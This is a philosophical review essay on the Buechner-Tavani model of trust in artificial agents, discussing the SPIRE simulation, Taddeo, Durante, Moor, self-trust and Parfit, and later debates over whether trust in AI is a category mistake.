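We can test whether a commitment is more than a response to incentives by seeing whether it lasts when the incentives run out. Glass and Grosz compared agents that knew their collaboration would end after week 52 with agents that treated it as open-ended. The two groups behaved alike until about ten weeks before the end, when they began to diverge sharply. By the last week, the agents that knew the end was coming defaulted nearly three times as often, even though brownie points made up half of their utility. If a colleague became this unreliable before retiring, we would conclude that we had been relying on their interest in keeping the job.

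Brownie points are the part of SPIRE that looks most like a norm, since they can make an agent give up income when nobody else would know. They act something like a conscience in the agent that makes a commitment. But SPIRE doesn't model a normative expectation in the agent that depends on the commitment, so that agent has nothing like resentment when the other agent breaks it.

### Taddeo: trust as a rational choice

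One could avoid this difficulty by dropping the normative expectation. Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, defines trust between artificial agents as the result of a rational choice, without appealing to feelings or mental states. An agent calculates how often a potential partner has succeeded at similar tasks and compares the proportion with a threshold. If the partner has succeeded 90 times out of 100 and the threshold is 0.8, the agent delegates the task and does not supervise it. The threshold must be high enough that delegating the task is a better choice than doing it alone.

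Taddeo holds that trust is a property of other relations, such as buying or delegating, and that it reduces the effort they take. She measures trust by the effort it saves. If *x* is the share of its resources that an agent spends on the task and its supervision, the level of trust is (1 − 2*x*)³. This level is 1 when the agent spends nothing, 0 when it spends half its resources, and −1, or complete distrust, when it spends all of them.

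SPIRE lacks a trusting party, but a slightly different version could have one. If its agents could see each other's records and choose their own partners, they could trust in Taddeo's sense. Grosz and colleagues planned to study agents with more information about their teammates, and cite work by Sandip Sen in which responsible agents did better in the long run when they took a partner's past behaviour into account.

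Buechner (2025) argues in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational* that a track record is not enough for trust. If Jill knows only that Jack has always done a certain task when she asked, then for all she knows he did it only because he felt like it, and next time he may not. Buechner thinks she should not trust him until she knows that he is responsible for the task and that he knows he is.

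This is too strong as an objection to *relying* on Jack, because a long enough record is good evidence even if we don't know what explains it. It is more convincing as an objection to calling such reliance trust. A record can also mislead, as it can in SPIRE, where the score counts only defaults. An agent that has refused twenty tempting offers has the same perfect score as one that never received any. Brownie points would distinguish them, but they are private. Someone choosing a partner by score alone could not tell commitment from lack of opportunity, which is the distinction Buechner and Tavani hoped the simulation would reveal to an experimenter.

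Taddeo grants that trust can involve more than rational choice, and offers a more general definition for cases that include people. Her account of artificial agents is useful to an engineer deciding when one program should delegate to another. But it makes trust between machines possible by defining it as well-founded reliance plus the saving of effort, so it cannot show that they trust each other in the sense of the five conditions. Buechner now denies that an artificial agent can know what it is to have a normative expectation.

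### Durante: does only reliance apply?

Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, asks whether we can trust artificial agents or only rely on them. According to Durante, those who think we can only rely on them want machines to be as predictable as possible and believe that trust needs a human relationship. Durante agrees that a fully predictable agent would leave nothing to trust, but replies that agents in a multi-agent system keep adapting to one another and are never fully predictable. Trust means acting on what one knows about another agent while accepting that part of its behaviour is beyond one's control.

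This argument gives reliance too small a role. In Holton's sense, one can rely on something despite doubts about it, as a farmer may rely on rain that might not come. An agent's unpredictability therefore does not show that our attitude to it is trust rather than mere reliance.

Durante has a better answer to the objection that machines cannot repent or fear punishment. A public record of failures could replace repentance, and a sanction can work without fear if it reduces the agent's chances to act. SPIRE's ranking policy is a mild version of this idea, since an agent that defaults is less likely to get good tasks. Grosz and colleagues also mention a harsher version, in which the team expels agents that default too often. These examples show that a group of programs can enforce a standard without having emotions, but not that any member holds the others to it, because a scheduler could apply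 the same penalties to agents that have no expectations.

Durante's own account of cooperation suggests a further doubt about whether SPIRE studies trust. A concert producer may sign a contract that provides compensation if a band fails to play, or use a recording so that a poor performance cannot spoil the show. The producer needs to trust the musicians only for what neither measure can secure, such as a great live performance. SPIRE's replacements and penalties resemble the contract because they make defaults rarer and less harmful, and so reduce the need for trust. To study trust itself, an experimenter would have to let agents choose whom to depend on without such protection, and make them respond differently to betrayal than to bad luck.

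## Later versions of the model and its reception

The 2011 paper left open whether people can trust artificial agents. In *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, Tavani (2015) uses the Buechner-Tavani model to argue that they can, but that this trust comes in levels. He bases the levels on James Moor's classification of machines.

### Moor's four kinds of agent and Tavani's levels of trust

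In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent, and he counts software as well as hardware as robots. An ethical impact agent merely has good or bad effects on people, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent is designed with ethical considerations built in, usually about safety or security, like a cash machine that checks the customer's funds and pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in many kinds of situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor imagines a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

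Tavani's levels of trust correspond loosely to these four kinds. They also reflect how autonomous the artificial agent is, how much the person risks, and whether the two interact directly. Ana's payment agent would be an implicit ethical agent on Moor's scale because its designers built it to guard against fraud. She risks some money and never interacts with it directly. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed might also be an implicit ethical agent, but the patient interacts with it directly and risks injury.

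Risk and directness also vary when people merely rely on things. Someone who crosses a rope bridge risks more than someone who puts books on a shelf, but that does not mean they trust the bridge. Of the three variables, only autonomy looks relevant to the difference between trust and reliance, and Moor's remarks limit how much it can contribute. Moor says that if a robot falls short of full ethical agency, we could hold it causally responsible for what it did and then repair or reprogram it, which is to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward it.

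Explicit ethical agents are Tavani's most promising case. Moor suggests judging such a robot by asking it to justify its decisions, and giving reasons is part of answering for something. If the payment agent could explain why it blocked Ana's card, consider her objection and reverse its decision, it would do some of what the bank now does on its behalf. But it still could not compensate her, and a good explanation would not show that it cared whether it had treated her fairly.

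### Trust as a way to save effort

In his 2013 article, Buechner argues that a relation is trust only if it saves resources for the person who trusts, especially the effort of working out everything that could go wrong.

He connects this with the frame problem in artificial intelligence. In his general version of the problem, an agent could reach a goal reliably only by doing something that takes more resources than it has. To predict where a ball will roll, for example, the agent would have to rule out that somebody picks it up, that something blocks its path, that it implodes, and so on without end. Yet people cross streets and make sandwiches without going through such lists, which raises the question of how they do it.

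Buechner thinks trust is part of the answer. The woman who leaves her cat with a neighbour cannot list everything that might stop him from feeding it, such as a jammed lock or a shop running out of the only food the cat will eat. She does not need to, because she trusts him to deal with whatever comes up. He is also better placed to notice trouble, and has taken responsibility for watching for it.

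A reviewer objected that a person can walk down a street without thinking about possible attackers, and that this hardly amounts to trusting everyone to save effort. Buechner agrees that not thinking about threats is not enough for trust. He also denies that a person could get the same benefit by deciding to ignore threats. That would be safe only if something alerted the walker when a threat was real. Without such an alert, she is not justified in reasoning that she would have noticed a threat and so nothing is wrong.

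People who trust plausibly do usually save effort in this way, but so do people who merely rely on something. The bookshelf's owner does not list the ways a shelf can fail before putting books on it. Trust can also take more effort than it saves, as when a father trusts his small daughter to bake a cake and then spends an hour cleaning the kitchen. Buechner could reply that the father at least did not have to foresee every spill. That is fair, but then saving effort cannot distinguish trust from reliance, and the normative expectation still has to do so.

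Buechner raises a more serious difficulty. To be justified in trusting someone, one needs reason to think them trustworthy. But getting that reason may require working out what could go wrong and whether that person would notice, which trust should make unnecessary. He leaves the problem to *Re-Thinking Trust and Trustworthiness in Digital Environments*, a paper with Tavani and the philosopher Judith Simon published in a 2014 conference volume. He later cites that paper and the 2011 paper for the account of how default trust extends to artificial agents.

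One solution is to check once and use the result many times. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Bob, who uses a medical AI system to classify images. When an image is difficult, he first studies an interface that shows how accurate and safe the system is. This takes effort, so by Ferrario's measure he trusts the system less on that occasion, but what he learns may justify checking less later. A bank can go further by testing its payment agent once on behalf of all its customers.

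This solution works as long as what was tested stays the same. If the bank updates the software every week, last month's test may be weak evidence about today's version, and someone has to keep checking. The solution applies to reliance as much as to trust, since engineers test bridges for everyone who will cross them.

### Self-trust

In *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, Buechner adds two conditions to the original five. The sixth replaces B with A throughout the definition, and the seventh calls the result self-trust. A must therefore expect her later self to do a certain thing, and must be responsible for doing it. Buechner thinks nobody can trust others without self-trust.

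He gives two main reasons. First, people change over time, and he thinks someone who could not trust herself to take the steps towards becoming who she wants to be would not understand what it is to trust another person to do something. The second reason concerns competence. Suppose a student applies a rule of logic correctly without knowing why it is valid, and a teacher offers to explain it. Before the student accepts the explanation, she has to judge whether the teacher deserves her trust. If she has no reason to trust her own judgment, she has no reason to accept her conclusion about the teacher.

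Buechner mentions Ulysses and the Sirens to show that we can expect things of our future selves even when they will be hard to do. But the story is a better example against him, because Ulysses did not trust his later self to resist the song. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and trusted them to keep him there.

Buechner considers the general objection that people may trust others with things they would not trust themselves to do. He replies that by self-trust he means confidence in one's basic ability to reason, without which one could not understand trust. Ulysses had that ability when he gave his orders. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the sixth condition, which requires A to expect of herself *the same action* she expects of B. A patient can trust a surgeon to remove her appendix without expecting to do it herself. The condition should require only that A trust her own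 judgment about whom to trust.

### What an artificial agent must know

People can trust each other without knowing any definition of trust, but Buechner holds that an artificial agent must have explicit knowledge of some model of trust before we say that it trusts. Otherwise, he argues, we would have no idea what the agent was doing, even if it behaved as the model predicts, and so we could not trust it in return.

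This is a good reason to want software whose workings we understand. It is a weaker reason to think that software without a definition of trust cannot trust, because an agent might trust even if we cannot tell that it does. Knowing the definition would not be enough for trust either, since a chatbot can recite the five conditions, as can a person who trusts nobody.

The requirement also creates a problem for Buechner's later view. The first of the five conditions is a normative expectation, and in 2025 he denied that an artificial agent can know what it is to have one. If the requirement and this denial are both correct, no artificial agent can know the Buechner-Tavani model in the way he requires, so none can trust anybody in the model's sense.

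### The argument against Parfit

Most of the 2020 paper is about what kind of self can trust itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's survival over time consists in physical and psychological facts, with no "deep further fact" about a self that owns them. The psychological relation, which he called R, has two parts, connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering what one did yesterday, and comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. If a woman remembers Monday on Tuesday, and remembers Tuesday on Wednesday, a chain connects her on Wednesday to herself on Monday, even if she has forgotten Monday by then.

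A view of this kind is reductionist about the self. Its opponents believe in a substantial self, something that has a person's thoughts and experiences and stays the same however much they change. Buechner argues that only the second view is compatible with trust:

1. To trust others, people must trust themselves.
2. Self-trust must last for a substantial time, perhaps more than a year.
3. If Parfit is right, a person may change so much in that time that the later self is in effect somebody else.
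4. It would then be imprudent to trust one's later self, and the later self would not be responsible for what the earlier one undertook.
5. So if Parfit is right, people cannot have the self-trust that trusting others requires.

Other people would face the same problem. If Jill believes that next year's Jill may be someone else, Jack cannot expect next year's Jill to keep a promise made this year.

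The third step relies only on the possibility that people will change beyond recognition. Most people remember their promises after a year and still have most of the same aims, so they are closely connected to their later selves by Parfit's own standard. Trust does not require certainty that they will stay the same, and under the model's fourth condition, the person who trusts can be mistaken.

A substantial self would not make Jill more dependable either. If she lost her memory and all her loyalties, the survival of the same self would give Jack no reason to trust her. She is likely to keep her promise because she remembers it and still cares about it, and these are the kinds of connection that matter on Parfit's view. Even if the later Jill were literally another person, that alone would be no reason to distrust her, since the passengers on Walker's subway platform trust people they have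 never met.

Responsibility is the stronger part of the argument, because it is not obvious that anyone deserves blame for what a barely connected earlier self did. But Buechner reports that Parfit thought reductionism could be defended as either compatible or incompatible with desert, and had found no argument to decide between the two. This would leave open whether reductionism is compatible with trust. Buechner says as much at one point, yet he concludes that they are incompatible.

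Buechner also applies the argument to machines. Parfit imagined a device that destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact copy on Mars. For Parfit, "he survived" and "a replica replaced him" describe the same facts. Buechner compares this with software that breaks down and is then repaired. He asks how other agents will know where to send their messages if convention determines whether the repaired program is the same agent. He also asks how a person could justifiably expect anything of an agent whose identity she has merely stipulated.

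Buechner and Tavani hold that people can trust airlines, so they should find it hard to reject a reply based on that example. When two airlines merge, law and contract determine which company owes a passenger her refund. She is not confused if she resents the merged airline for refusing to pay, even though its obligation is a matter of convention. Engineers can likewise give a repaired program its old address and duties. We can use such conventions to decide where to direct an expectation, even when there is no substantial self behind them, as with an airline.

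Buechner imagines a case in which nobody has a substantial self but everyone falsely believes that people do. He says trust would remain stable as long as no one found out. This concedes a good deal, because it means trust depends on what people believe about selves rather than on whether selves exist.

He says something similar about machines. He leaves open whether a computer could have a substantial self, which he thinks is perhaps as hard a question as whether one could be conscious. But he conjectures that artificial agents without such a self could still trust and be trusted if they have the *concept* of one and can reason with it, though he leaves the demonstration to another paper. If this is enough for a machine, it should also be enough for Parfit, who reasoned with the concept for much of his book.

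### Institutions, developers and social relations

Other philosophers have looked to the people around the machine for a more ordinary basis for trust. De Laat's *Trusting the (ro)botic other* (2016) discusses zones of trust directly. According to de Laat, people who trust an institution assume that it has tested its robots behind the scenes, so they treat the robots as trustworthy, though strictly speaking they rely on the institution's accountability. Their trust in the machines themselves is non-normative and grows slowly as they see the results.

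This is close to what Ana's double charge suggested, since only the bank could answer for it. De Laat also considers whether people could trust machines the way they sometimes trust strangers. They act as if they trust a stranger and rely on the moral pressure of being trusted to make the stranger honour that trust. This would require machines that are moral, or skilled at seeming so, and de Laat dismisses both prospects as science fiction, immoral or both.

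His more practical proposal concerns teams in which people and robots work closely together. The human members need an accurate idea of how their robots behave, but their trust in the robots stays non-normative. Outsiders can have normative trust in the team as a whole, because human operators deal with them on its behalf. If Ana could ring an employee who works alongside the payment agent and can overrule it, she would have a particular person to trust. This would not help if the employee could only read out the software's decisions.

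In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, published in the same journal issue as Buechner and Tavani's paper, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) complain that research concentrates on artificial agents and the people who meet them after release. They argue that those who design, implement and deploy the agents are crucial to any discussion of trust. The five conditions cover only A and B and leave out the programmer. Yet a programmer who knowingly releases a faulty payment agent has wronged Ana in a way that the agent has not. When hundreds of people have worked on a system, it may be hard to identify who is responsible, and Walker's idea of diffuse trust in an organisation is useful in such cases.

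Mark Coeckelbergh takes a different approach. Ferrario notes that he contrasts a "contractarian-individualist" account of trust in robots, in which separate individuals decide whether to trust, with a "phenomenological-social" one. Coeckelbergh favours the second account, in which people already stand in social relations and trust is part of those relations before anyone reflects on it. For example, a person who has lived with a household robot for years may trust it without ever having decided to.

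Walker's default trust is also unreflective, so this approach suits the model's account of familiar settings. The machine no longer has to meet much of what the five conditions require, because what matters is the robot's role in people's lives. But the approach explains how trust arises better than when it is deserved, since people can become just as attached to a robot that reports their conversations to an advertiser.

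### Is trust in AI a category mistake?

The dispute has since widened from robots and trading programs to AI systems in general. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, quotes two critics who say it is a "category error" to apply trust to AI, because AI is not the kind of thing one can trust. He divides accounts of trust into agent-centred ones, on which only beings with advanced capacities can be trusted, and non-agential ones. He lists Buechner and Tavani's account as non-agential, but Walker's and Holton's as agent-centred.

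This split reflects the model's trouble with responsibility, which other non-agential accounts avoid by defining trust differently. On C. Thi Nguyen's account, as Viehoff describes it, to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to question whether it will come through, and one can trust even a climbing rope. Philip Nickel's account is closer to the model. A doctor who gives a diagnostic system discretion can expect it to serve its purpose, while blame for a failure goes to its designer. Under this account, Ana could hold the payment agent to a standard and resent only the people behind it.

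The accounts can give different results for the same case. The people of Königsberg are said to have set their routines by Immanuel Kant's punctual walks. They only relied on him according to an agent-centred account, since he owed them nothing, but according to Nguyen's account they trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

Viehoff asks which concept of trust it would be best to have, rather than which account is true. He wants a concept that distinguishes trust from reliance, helps explain cooperation, makes sense of feelings of betrayal, and accounts for distrust. He thinks the choice would not matter if everyone shared one concept and knew what they meant by it. But people mean different things by trust, and he argues that critics of trust in AI have overlooked a drawback of their position, which is that if it is a mistake to trust a machine, it is also a mistake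 to distrust one.

The word "unreliable" can replace talk of distrust when a program makes random errors, but a medical program that steers patients towards the cheapest treatment may do so reliably. A patient has reason to be suspicious of its advice, and "distrust" is the natural word for her attitude, though its proper object may be the insurer who ordered the program. The Buechner-Tavani conditions do not define distrust, and denying one of them would not define it either, since a person who has never heard of a program neither trusts nor distrusts it.

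More recent papers still disagree on the question. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that trust helps us overcome vulnerability because the trusted party can respond to that vulnerability. It holds that institutions and animals may be able to do this but narrow AI systems cannot, so we should trust those who can. Zanotti and colleagues, in *Keep Trusting*, treat trust in AI and trust in people as distinct notions with a common core. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, objects to treating an autonomous car like a bookshelf, since the car makes decisions that can kill people. Donati suggests that trust lies on a spectrum, with such machines somewhere between people and objects.

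High stakes alone cannot establish this, because a collapsing bridge also kills people. Donati recognizes the problem and compares a landmine with an autonomous weapon, which assesses the situation before it decides whether to attack. This difference is real and resembles the one Tavani marks with his variable of autonomy. It lets us demand more of the weapon's makers and commanders, but the spectrum does not settle whether we can demand anything of the weapon itself.

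Ferrario starts from reliance and, building on Taddeo, treats trust as a measure of how efficient that reliance is. On this view, all reliance involves some degree of trust. Researchers can measure trust defined this way, but the definition, like Taddeo's, leaves out the normative expectation. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust*, instead hold that trustworthiness belongs to a network in which people still play a fundamental part, rather than to the artefact alone. Their view better fits Ana's case, in which the bank answered for the software.

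### How far the model has spread

Buechner, Tavani and Carr have done much of the detailed work on the model. Carr ends *Trust distinguishing kinds, forms and degrees. Part I* by comparing his context-based trust with Buechner and Tavani's theory, and finds both support and differences. Buechner thanks Carr and Tavani for discussions that led to ideas in the 2020 paper. De Laat cites the 2011 paper and Tavani's work on levels, and Kearns summarises the model at length. Viehoff lists it among accounts that extend trust to machines.

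Some recent work on the question the model addresses does not mention it. Donati reviews both sides of the dispute without citing Buechner or Tavani, and Ferrario does not cite them either, though both papers cite Taddeo.
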